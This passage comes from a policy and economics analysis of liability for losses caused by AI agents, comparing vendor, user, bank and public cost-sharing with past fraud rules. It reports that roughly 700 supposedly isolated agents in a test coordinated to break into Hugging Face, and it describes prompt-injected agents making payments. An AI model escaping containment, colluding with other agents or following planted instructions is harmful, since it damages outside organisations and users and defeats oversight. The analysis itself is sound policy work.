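For stolen money, however, many US courts apply the *economic loss rule*, which usually prevents people from using negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses. The rule has exceptions that vary by state. Where it applies, the victim is left with a contract claim, which is subject to the vendor's liability cap.

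Product liability also requires a product, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information, but that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app after a teenager's death. Florida's attorney general has since made a similar argument against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). That article summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects lawsuits over agents that lack adequate safeguards. The firm also warns that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled. If most household agents ran in their own virtual machines, a vendor that skipped isolation would be easier to sue, so one company's better containment can increase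 the pressure on its rivals.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and a vendor can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 therefore makes containment more valuable to a vendor only in cases the vendor could otherwise have won by blaming the agent.

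The word "used" means the law also covers households. If an agent sends false messages from a user's account and a recipient sues, neither the user nor the vendor can use the agent's autonomy as a defense. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls that Air Canada made a similar argument, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for the person or organization that deploys it. Under that rule, an airline would bear the loss its chatbot causes, and a user could bear the loss a household agent causes, unless the court considers the vendor the deployer.

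Websites can also take legal action against a vendor. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts. The users had given permission, but Amazon hadn't. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling holds, vendors will have a strong reason to keep agents off sites that haven't allowed them. This containment protects a site's control over access, but it may do nothing to prevent a bad purchase on a site that allows agents.

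### The federal inquiries and California's lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a vendor without waiting for users to sue. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

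The subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. A company acts deceptively if it misleads customers about something important, for example by advertising isolation it doesn't provide. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Weak containment might meet that test, because most households can't inspect a vendor's servers.

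An investigation can cost a vendor money even if it ends without a penalty. Anthropic has said that this investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. That gives vendors a reason to prevent incidents and keep records of their safeguards. The rule against deception may also make some vendors more careful about what they promise without making their agents safer.

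On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over failing to contain its AI agents, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In July, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, not a consumer product, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organization METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

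If the state wins, companies will have more reason to isolate agents during testing. The effect on household agents is less certain. A court could apply the same reasoning about foreseeable escapes in a later consumer case, but a user whose agent paid the wrong person would still face the economic loss rule and the vendor's terms. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic breached other organizations during testing, and that it is legally unclear who should pay. The EU's Product Liability Directive wouldn't compensate those organizations, because only natural persons can claim under it.

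### What insurers exclude and how they price the rest

Insurance can pay a vendor's damages under any of these rules, but insurers are wary of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from businesses' general liability policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to exclude them.

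Insurers are cautious partly because one flaw can affect every user of an agent at once. Suppose an insurer covers a million users, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $2,000 theft. It can expect about 10,000 claims a year, totaling about $20 million. If a single flaw leads to a $2,000 theft from every user in the same week, the insurer owes $2 billion.

Even the largest companies have limited coverage. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Paying for 150,000 thefts of $2,000 each would use up $300 million. A vendor has to pay any damages beyond its coverage itself, which gives it more reason to contain its agents if it has the money to lose.

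Some specialists sell insurance for AI failures, mainly to businesses. Armilla offers a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests agents against a safety standard before insuring them. Such insurance could reward containment with lower premiums. If containment cut the annual chance of a $2,000 theft from 3% to 1%, an insurer charging 30% more than the expected loss would lower its yearly premium from $78 to $26. The $52 saving would more than cover $36 of containment. But insurers don't have a long record of agent losses to base prices on, and a test of how accurately an agent works may reveal little about the damage it could do.

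A household's ordinary insurance may not help. A widely used version of the standard US homeowner's policy pays up to $500 when somebody uses the customer's bank card or other means of account access without permission. It pays nothing if the customer had entrusted the card or access to the person who used it. An insurer could argue that a customer who gave an agent a bank password had entrusted it with access, much as a bank can argue under Regulation E.

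## What happened when earlier security costs were moved to another party?

Insurers have no long record of losses from agents, but regulators, card networks and governments have previously moved the costs of cash-machine fraud, counterfeit cards, payments to scammers and infected home computers from one party to another. The party that took on the cost usually did more to prevent losses. It is less clear how much total losses fell, because criminals changed their methods and other conditions changed at the same time.

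### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

Around 1990, most cash machines used some version of the same IBM security system, but American and British banks handled complaints differently. An American court had accepted a customer's word that she hadn't made a withdrawal over that of the bank's experts, who said she must have. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks had no such duty. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 survey of bank fraud, reports that British banks told customers who disputed withdrawals that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

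According to Anderson, the American rule encouraged the development of security technology such as cryptography and video. It also led some customers to lie, which cost the average US bank about $15,000 a year. If that average held for all roughly 10,000 American banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks, false claims cost them about $150 million a year.

The British approach made it harder for banks to notice their own problems. Dishonest employees could steal with little risk because the bank would blame the customer, and there was no central record of complaints to reveal a pattern. Most thefts by bank employees took place near the victim's home, yet banks argued that a disputed withdrawal there had to be the customer's fault because a computer fault would cause errors all over the country.

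In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash-machine transactions. Hundreds of customers were suing the banks, and under that pressure the official error rate rose to one in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's figure. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have a problem at some point.

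This evidence doesn't establish Anderson's 2001 claim that American banks had much less fraud than European ones while spending less on security. The 1993 survey explains how frauds happened and how British banks avoided responsibility, but it doesn't compare total spending or losses in Britain and the United States. Reliable British totals may not have existed, since a bank that blames its customers has little reason to count fraud. Anderson was also advising the customers who were suing the banks. In many countries, organized criminals ignored cash machines for years, then caused a sharp rise in losses when they began targeting them. A difference in fraud between two countries could therefore be due to differences in criminal activity as much as to differences in refund rules.

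Liability did not make American banks careful in every way. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centers had bought security modules, devices that keep a bank's programmers from seeing customers' PINs.

### Chip cards in American shops

A chip card creates a new code for each purchase, so it is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe card. The chip helps only if the bank has issued one and the shop has a terminal that can read it, so banks and shops each had a reason to wait for the other.

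Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card generally bore the loss from in-store fraud, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. The card networks then moved the loss to whichever side had done less to adopt chips, as the law firm Orrick (2015) explains. This mainly affected shops without chip terminals, which now had to pay if a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy there. The networks didn't need a new law, because banks and shops already had to follow network rules to take part.

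Card issuers and retailers spent millions of dollars on upgrades before the deadline, according to *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) from the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. For credit cards and ordinary debit cards, the share of in-store payments in which a chip terminal read a chip card rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Kansas City Fed.

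Small shops had less reason to replace their terminals quickly. Suppose counterfeit fraud costs a shop 4.4 cents per $100 of card sales, roughly the peak rate on some debit networks, and a new terminal costs $400 and lasts five years, or $80 a year. A shop with $1 million in yearly card sales would risk losing $440 a year to fraud, so the terminal would be worth buying. A shop with $50,000 would risk losing $22, so it would be better off keeping its old terminal unless counterfeiters began targeting it. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change, though they expected the share to fall as more shops bought terminals.

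PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports that counterfeit fraud costs fell 54% in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chips. That figure excludes retailers that hadn't switched, where counterfeiters could still use copied magnetic stripes.

Figures for debit cards as a whole are less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed (2025) separates networks that authorize and settle a payment with a single message, usually after the customer enters a PIN, from networks that use two messages. On single-message networks, counterfeit fraud rose from 3.2 cents per $100 of in-store spending in 2015 to 4.4 cents in 2017, then fell to 1.7 cents in 2021. On dual-message networks, the counterfeit rate didn't fall. So the rule appears to have changed who bought equipment much faster than it reduced fraud.

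Many people in the industry also believed that chips had pushed criminals to shop online, where a stolen card number works without the card. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* describes this shift as an established fact. But for debit cards, the Kansas City Fed found that the fraud rate on purchases made without the physical card didn't rise significantly from 2015 to 2017 (the increase was less than 3 cents per $100) and then fell until 2019. One possible reason is that criminals could still use counterfeit cards in shops and had little need to move online. Even at a steady fraud rate, though, online losses double if online spending doubles.

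### Refunds for people tricked into paying

Britain's refund rule is the closest of the four cases to that of a manipulated agent, because it covers payments that customers made themselves. In *authorized push payment* (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder awaiting payment.

Until October 2024, refunds for UK scam victims depended on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023 and most other firms refunded 17%. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, even though it had given the criminal an account.

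Since 7 October 2024, almost all UK banks and payment firms have had to refund eligible victims, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who wasn't careful enough. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover card payments, payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

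Refunds are limited to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. If a customer loses £2,000 and the bank deducts the full £100, the two firms pay £950 each. If the customer loses £100,000, each firm has to pay at most £42,500, which could leave the customer at least £15,000 short. More than 99% of eligible claims are below the limit.

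Firms invested most where their liability grew most. One firm outside the old code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection models, a system for holding risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already gave refunds mostly improved existing controls, but they too had a new reason to look for criminals among their own account holders.

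Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses in the rule's first year were £73 million, or 21%, below their 2023 level. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One would expect this pattern if the rule worked, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve the next year anyway.

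The value of the rule depends heavily on what else one counts.

| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +£73 million |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and reporting | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| **Net benefit from these two items** | **£17 million to £29 million** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | +£18 million |
| Rise in scam payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
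| **Net benefit from all four items** | **−£4 million to £8 million** |

Nobody knows how much of the rise in losses from payments abroad was due to the rule. These losses were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then almost tripled by 2025, from £21 million to £60 million, which makes some displacement likely. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that increase began before the regulator had settled the rule. Frontier Economics thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, in which case the table understates the benefit. It couldn't test this because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Britain was also extending a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account, though the largest banks had used it since 2020.

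The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), objects that APP fraud losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Its figures differ from Frontier Economics' because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. UK Finance also includes businesses and payments abroad. Victims of investment scams may take about 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably came from scams before the rule.

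Losses rose again in the first half of 2026, by 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). An 18-month reporting delay could still explain this rise, because claims from that period would come from scams in the second half of 2024, around the time the rule began. If losses keep rising in 2027, reporting delays will no longer be a good explanation.

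Victims recover more of their money than before the rule. The share of all APP losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. For eligible claims, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money lost between October 2024 and March 2026. They refunded a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly £1,240 per eligible claim. Firms' total refunds were about the same as before the rule because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Refunds still vary by firm, from 21% to 94% of losses.

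Some critics had expected the rule to make customers careless, but the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care. That is limited evidence that customers stayed careful, because firms told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. A better reason to doubt that the rule caused moral hazard is that only 24% of consumers had heard of it in January 2025, and people can't rely on a refund they don't know about. Users of AI agents might become less careful if vendors advertised refunds.

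The rule also leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banks call for the strictest duties on the largest online platforms, because so many scams start there. The banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but the regulator also wants technology and telephone companies to do more. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), it planned to publish figures by the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use, and to consult in December on changes to the refund rule. The United States hasn't followed Britain's example. Pape's *GOP fraud plan* (2026) reports that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee declined in July to make banks cover losses from scams in which the customer authorized the payment.

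### Internet providers and infected computers

An infected home computer can send spam or attack websites for years without its owner noticing. The people it harms can see its internet address but usually don't know who the owner is. The owner's internet provider knows, and can warn the owner or cut off the connection.

Efforts to fight these infections had mostly focused on the computers' owners. Around 2010, attention turned to internet providers, and a group of Dutch providers signed an agreement to fight networks of infected computers. This moved work to the providers, but they didn't have to compensate anyone harmed by their customers' computers. The case therefore tests what happens when a company takes on a task without bearing the cost of failure.

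*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, a 2010 study for the OECD, measured infections with a spam trap, a system set up to receive junk mail. Between 2005 and 2008, 138 million internet addresses connected to it. According to Télécom Paris (2017), 10 providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses that sent spam, and 50 providers accounted for more than half. A government that wanted fewer infected computers could therefore approach 50 companies instead of millions of households.

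Internet providers in similar conditions could differ tenfold in their number of infected machines, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010). These differences were fairly stable even though attacks changed quickly, which suggests that a provider's own practices mattered. Large providers had fewer infections per customer on average, and government efforts seemed to help.

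Three of the Dutch providers offer a closer comparison, because they believed their customers were much alike. One still had up to three times as many infections per customer as another, according to the Internet Governance Project's *ISP Security Performance and the Cost of Botnet Mitigation* (2011). The best performer had a fully automated system that collected public reports of infections, discarded likely false alarms, contacted the customer and quarantined the connection if the evidence was strong enough. The providers credited such practices for the difference, but nobody had assigned customers to providers at random.

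Counting addresses can also make one infected computer look like several, because many providers give a household a new address from time to time. A provider that changes addresses every day will seem worse than one that changes them once a year. A spam trap also can't detect when criminals use infected computers for purposes other than spam.

All three Dutch providers had signed the same agreement, but their results differed widely. A provider that quarantines a customer risks an angry phone call and a cancellation, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Some providers will probably do little unless they face a penalty.

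### Zeltser's four waves

Banks have also taken on the security of their customers' computers and phones. Zeltser, a security specialist writing in 2026, describes four waves of this.

| Period | What put pressure on banks | What banks added |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | US regulators' guidance on secure logins | A picture the customer would recognize at login, and code-generating devices for businesses |
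| 2008–2013 | Malware inside browsers, and lawsuits over business accounts | Recognition of the customer's device, and confirmation through a separate channel |
| 2013–2020 | Malware on phones | Tamper-resistant apps, and checks on how the user types |
| 2019–2026 | EU security rules and UK refunds | Approval codes that work only for one payee and amount |

Zeltser argues that regulation and liability drove every wave, and predicts a fifth once courts and regulators decide who pays when a compromised agent makes a payment. Banks and other online services would then have to build defenses outside the agent, since an attacker may control it. Germany's chipTAN system already does this for people by having customers check the payee and amount on a separate device before the bank accepts a payment. A similar device would stop a mail agent from paying a stranger, but it would bring back a prompt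 for every payment.

The history fits Zeltser's argument only in part. Phone malware alone could explain the wave that began in 2013, because a bank that expects more theft has reason to spend more even if the rules stay the same. The history also covers what banks installed, and those measures may not have reduced losses. Researchers showed within a year how to get around the login picture, and customers ignored its absence.

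Early signs for the fifth wave are mixed. In April 2026, American Express committed to covering certain purchases by agents, which gives it a reason to check them. Several large banks have instead blocked outside agents or written terms that make the customer responsible.

### How agents differ

Agents share some features with all four cases. Most users can't inspect the systems that put them at risk, just as a British bank customer couldn't examine a cash machine. Millions of people use the same few cloud agents, so a small number of companies could protect them. Attackers can also switch to less protected payment methods. If banks had to refund bad payments by agents but cryptocurrency exchanges didn't, attackers would probably plant instructions for the agent to buy cryptocurrency.

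The clearest difference is that banks, shops that accept cards and internet providers are easy to find and charge. Banks need a license, and shops need a contract to accept cards. The same kind of pressure could work on Meta or OpenAI, but a person who installs OpenClaw may have no vendor to charge. The model provider could act like an internet provider. It handles every request the agent sends to the model, knows which account is paying, and could warn or suspend a user whose agent seems to be following an attacker's instructions. That wouldn't work for people who run the model on their own computer, and it would require the provider to examine private mail.

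Card networks could also identify the side at fault from simple facts, such as whether the shop's terminal could read a chip. Containment has no equally simple test. Two vendors can both advertise a sandbox even if one blocks all unknown web addresses and the other blocks none. After a bad payment, it may be unclear whether the user gave a vague instruction, the model made a mistake or someone manipulated the model through an email. A rule like the one for chip cards would first need an agreed standard for containment and a record of what the agent read and did.

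Refunds also work better for stolen money, the main loss in the three payment cases, than for deleted photos or leaked letters. Of the four cases, infected computers were the only one in which the harm fell mainly on people outside the business relationship, and the companies in that case did not have to pay for it.

Britain could also measure the effect of its rule because the regulator required firms handling 95% of the relevant payments to supply monthly figures. Even so, two careful counts gave opposite results. No similar count exists for agents, so a government that moved agent losses to vendors now would have no reliable earlier figure to compare the results with.

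## Which party should bear the cost?

Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. For agents, the best rule depends on who can contain them most cheaply and on how everyone else behaves once they no longer bear the loss.

### The least-cost avoider

The idea of the least-cost avoider goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) starts from an imaginary world in which everyone is fully informed and bargaining costs nothing. In that world, precautions are efficient no matter who the law makes pay for the harm. If users had to pay for leaks and a vendor could prevent them for $3, users would pay the vendor to do so.

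Because bargaining is expensive in practice and people lack information, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, they would charge the party that can most easily correct a wrong assignment of the cost by paying someone else to avoid the accident.

This fallback favors charging the vendor of a popular agent. If it turns out that users can avoid the harm at lower cost, the vendor can offer a discount to everyone who sets a low spending limit. If the law wrongly charges a million users instead, they would have to organize to pay the vendor to change its product, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

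### One incident under three rules

In the earlier externality example, an incident cost the user $200 and outsiders $300, and $12 of containment cut the yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 1%. Suppose the vendor can provide the same containment for $3, because it does the engineering once for all its users.

| Who answers for the loss | Who contains the agent | Cost of containment | Expected losses | Total per year |
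|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for their own $200 only | Nobody | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| The user, for all $500 | The user | $12 | $5 | $17 |
| The vendor, for all $500 | The vendor | $3 | $5 | $8 |

As before, a user who is responsible only for their own loss won't spend $12 on containment to save $8. A party responsible for the full $500 loss would save $20 by containing the agent, so either the user or the vendor would do it in that position, but the vendor would spend $9 less.

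The comparison assumes that users can't buy the vendor's cheaper version. If they could tell a well-contained agent from a badly contained one, a vendor could sell them containment for $5, and the total would be $8 under all three rules. The case for charging the vendor therefore depends partly on users being unable to tell the difference.

Users may also take more risks when the vendor covers their losses, such as connecting a second bank account and letting the agent send mail freely. If an incident then costs $1,500, the vendor rule costs $3 plus 1% of $1,500, or $18 a year, compared with $17 when the user bears all losses and keeps access narrow. The vendor rule is more expensive whenever an incident costs more than $1,400.

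These totals leave out what the wider access is worth to the user. It adds $10 a year to expected losses, so it is a good choice for a user who gets more than $10 of convenience a year from it. But a fully covered user would grant it for just 50 cents of convenience.

One solution is for the vendor to pay the first $500 of losses from an incident and the user to pay the rest. The vendor still has good reason to spend $3 on containment, and the user has to weigh the extra access against its true cost. But the vendor's share can't be too small. If every victim claims, containment saves the vendor money once its share exceeds $75 per incident. If only one victim in 20 claims, the share has to exceed $1,500, which is far above the caps in vendors' current terms.

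### Harms that both sides can prevent

The search for a least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, as Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out. Many agent losses don't fit, because the vendor's isolation and the user's restraint each remove part of the risk. In Shavell's general version, the injurer spends *x* on care, the victim spends *y*, and an accident that causes harm *h* has probability *p*(*x*, *y*). The best outcome minimizes:

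*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *h*

Suppose the user can also lower the agent's card limit, which takes three minutes a year, worth $1.

| Precautions | Yearly chance of a $500 incident | Cost of precautions | Expected losses | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Card limit only | 4% | $1 | $20 | $21 |
| Vendor's containment only | 1% | $3 | $5 | $8 |
| Both | 0.4% | $4 | $2 | $6 |

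Taking both precautions is best. But under *strict liability*, the vendor pays for any harm its product causes, no matter how careful the vendor was, so a fully refunded user has no reason to set the limit.

In Shavell's analysis, the law can make both sides act in two ways. It can keep strict liability but deny refunds to careless victims, a defense known as *contributory negligence*. A user who skips the limit then faces an average loss of $2 a year to save $1 of effort. Or the law can use a *negligence rule*, under which the vendor pays only if it was careless. A careful vendor then owes nothing and the user bears any remaining loss, so setting the limit saves the user $1.20 for $1 of effort.

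Either rule works only if courts know what counts as reasonable care. This is easier to determine for a spending limit than for a request to approve a command that the user can't read.

Neither rule leads both vendors and users to the right amount of activity. Under negligence, a careful vendor's price leaves out the cost of accidents that still happen, so people use the agent too much. Under strict liability with the defense, careful users are compensated for their losses, so they connect the agent to too many accounts. Shavell (1980) proved in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that no rule based only on care and harm can fix both problems, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.

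A fine could achieve this by making the injurer pay the state for the harm while victims bear their own losses. But a household that lost $200 may object if the vendor's payment goes to the treasury.

### August and Tunca's comparison for software

In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) modeled software whose users have to install security updates. Installing updates takes effort, and users who skip them increase the risk for everyone else. They compared three policies: the vendor pays for users' losses, the vendor pays for users' costs of updating, or the government sets a minimum security standard. The best policy depends on how often attackers strike before an update exists (a *zero-day* attack).

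Making the vendor pay for losses did not improve overall welfare when the software's security was held constant. When the vendor could invest in better security, it helped only if zero-day attacks were rare enough. According to August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, the main reason is that the vendor tends to limit its liability by charging more so that fewer people use the product, and some people who would have benefited from it go without.

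A government standard can be the best of the three when zero-day attacks are rare. When they are common and updating isn't too expensive, the best policy is for the vendor to pay part of users' updating costs. August suggests a discount for customers who keep their software up to date, since a vendor can check whether they do. An agent vendor could do the same for users who keep containment on. In the running example, a $5 discount would lower the user's cost from $12 to $7, less than the $8 that containment saves them. The user would then contain the agent, and the total cost would fall from $25 to $17.

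Prompt injection resembles a zero-day attack because no update stops every planted instruction, which is a reason to share the cost of containment rather than make vendors pay for every loss. But August and Tunca's model is about flaws that updates repair, while containment can limit the damage from an attack that nobody foresaw. A law based on their results would need an agreed definition of a zero-day attack. *Who Should be Responsible for Software Security?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that their definition leaves out Stuxnet, which many people consider an obvious example.

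Lam (2015) also finds full vendor liability inefficient, but concludes that partial liability combined with a minimum standard can restore efficiency.

### Charging the vendor

One reason to charge the vendor is that it can protect millions of users with one change and sees attacks on all of them. Making the vendor pay for harm also helps when buyers misjudge the risk. In an example from Shavell's 1980 article, if restaurants pay for food poisoning, the price of a meal includes the expected cost, so diners buy the right number of meals even if they don't know the risk. This argument applies only to harm that money can compensate for, which may not include the leak of private letters.

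Trust is another reason. Visa is building purchasing agents with OpenAI, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer doesn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't.

US courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both very dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls the second condition a serious mistake, because it excludes every common dangerous activity. Under that condition, the case for strict liability would weaken as household agents became more common.

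The main objection is that vendors would raise prices and release products more slowly. In the running example, the vendor would need to charge $8 more to cover containment and the remaining losses. The user would no longer bear $10 of expected losses, so would still gain $2, and outsiders would gain $15. But if fear of lawsuits delayed a feature worth $40 a year by six months, each user would lose $20, more than the combined $17 gain in a year. That loss would happen only once, though, and the $17 gain would recur every year.

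The objection is stronger for losses the vendor can't prevent, since the vendor can only raise prices to cover them or leave the market. *Bad Code*, Lawfare's series on software liability, warns that liability without realistic limits could crush the industry. Some economists doubt the value of product liability more generally. Hylton (2013) cites a cost-benefit analysis by Polinsky and Shavell, which found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and a reply by Goldberg and Zipursky, who think the case is easy to make.

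Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal costs for every dollar a victim receives. At one dollar of legal costs per dollar received, the vendor rule would cost $13 a year instead of $8. That is still less than the $17 under the user rule, which would also have legal costs when outsiders sued.

### Leaving the loss with the user

Users know what is in their mailboxes and decide which accounts to connect. Their risks differ, and those at low risk have little reason to pay for others' protection. If users bear their own losses, nobody has to go to court over them, and experimental agents stay cheap.

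However, many users can't judge the risk. The $17 total is based on a user who knows the yearly chance of an incident is 5%. A user who thinks it is 2% expects containment to save at most $10 and won't pay $12 for it, so the total stays at $25. Even users who know the odds may choose badly, as the bank experiment showed.

If users were liable for all losses, outsiders would also have to find out whose agent leaked their letters and then sue for $300. Most outsiders probably wouldn't, so in practice users would often bear only their own losses.

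*Information Security and Externalities*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that for ordinary software, neither the vendor nor the owner of the attacked network should bear 100% of the liability. At the time, the owner bore all the cost. For agents, a fair split would make users liable for choices a household can understand, such as a spending limit, but not for flaws in a sandbox.

### Banks, platforms and rival agents

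A bank can hold a suspicious payment, and it already has staff and systems for refunds. It can also protect people whose agent has no vendor. Earlier shifts of liability led banks to spend more on prevention.

But a bank that has to pay refunds may block agents even when the agents are worth more to customers than the refunds would cost. A platform may also want to block a rival's agent to protect its own assistant or advertising, and can present the block as a security measure.

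Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a compromise in which users could authorize a certified agent to do what they may already do in their own accounts. The certification standards would cover matters such as security, records of the agent's actions, and the user's ability to withdraw permission. Platforms could refuse uncertified agents and suspend certified ones on evidence of a problem, but couldn't reject a certified agent just because it was automated.

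Zhang and Xu would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control each risk.

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions beyond the user's permission, privacy breaches by the agent, missing records, misleading claims of compliance |
| Platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, favoring its own products in the name of security, careless login security |
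| Account holder | Knowingly authorizing a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failure to update standards after learning of a risk |

This differs sharply from the terms several US banks adopted in November. If an agent is allowed to pay only the electric company but pays a stranger, Zhang and Xu would hold its provider responsible, while Citi's terms put the loss on the customer unless the law requires otherwise. The earlier example of an agent tricked into buying a gift card is harder, because a purchase within the spending limit may be formally permitted.

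Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their model doesn't prove this division is best. Their simulations use values they chose rather than market data. In one based on online shopping, agent providers invest 47% of the ideal amount when the platform can exclude them at will, and 94% under certification. The market has an assumed value of $50 billion, and the gain from certification includes $3.73 billion a year from the added investment and $0.05 billion from lower risk. The simulation therefore supports certification mainly as a way to stop platforms from discouraging investment in useful agents.

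It also matters who certifies agents. Platforms know their own systems best but have an interest in excluding rivals, while governments may update standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public oversight when a platform competes with the agents it judges. Vendors still shouldn't be able to choose a lenient auditor, as Anderson found they could under earlier security schemes.

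### Public money

Public funding makes the most sense for shared tools, such as free sandboxes, that each vendor would rather someone else paid for. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the infrastructure for verifying AI's work as a public good.

A government could also subsidize containment directly. With a subsidy of $5 each, users would spend the other $7 themselves, as they would with the vendor discount. For a million users, the subsidy would take $5 million of public money and lower total costs by $8 million a year. This would work even if the agent had no vendor.

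Critics can reasonably object that taxpayers would be subsidizing carelessness, though how serious this is depends on what the money buys. If the government refunded losses, neither users nor vendors would have a financial reason to contain agents. The yearly cost would remain $25 per user, or rise to $75 if users granted the wider access that makes an incident cost $1,500.

Subsidizing containment avoids most of this problem, because users still bear their own losses. But some of the subsidy would go to people who would have contained their agents anyway. If one user in ten already did so, a tenth of the subsidy would not change anyone's behavior.

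### Free agents with nobody able to pay

If a million people ran OpenClaw without containment, expected losses at the rates above would be $25 million a year. Volunteers who had to pay for those losses would probably stop publishing, or carry on knowing they could never pay. Legal scholars call a party *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Liability gives such a party too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns.

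One remedy in Shavell's survey is to charge someone who has money and some control over the risk. For OpenClaw, that party could be the company that rents out the server or provides the model. A hosting company that sells ready-made OpenClaw servers can isolate the agent on all of them. A model provider has less control, since it may not know what kind of computer the agent runs on.

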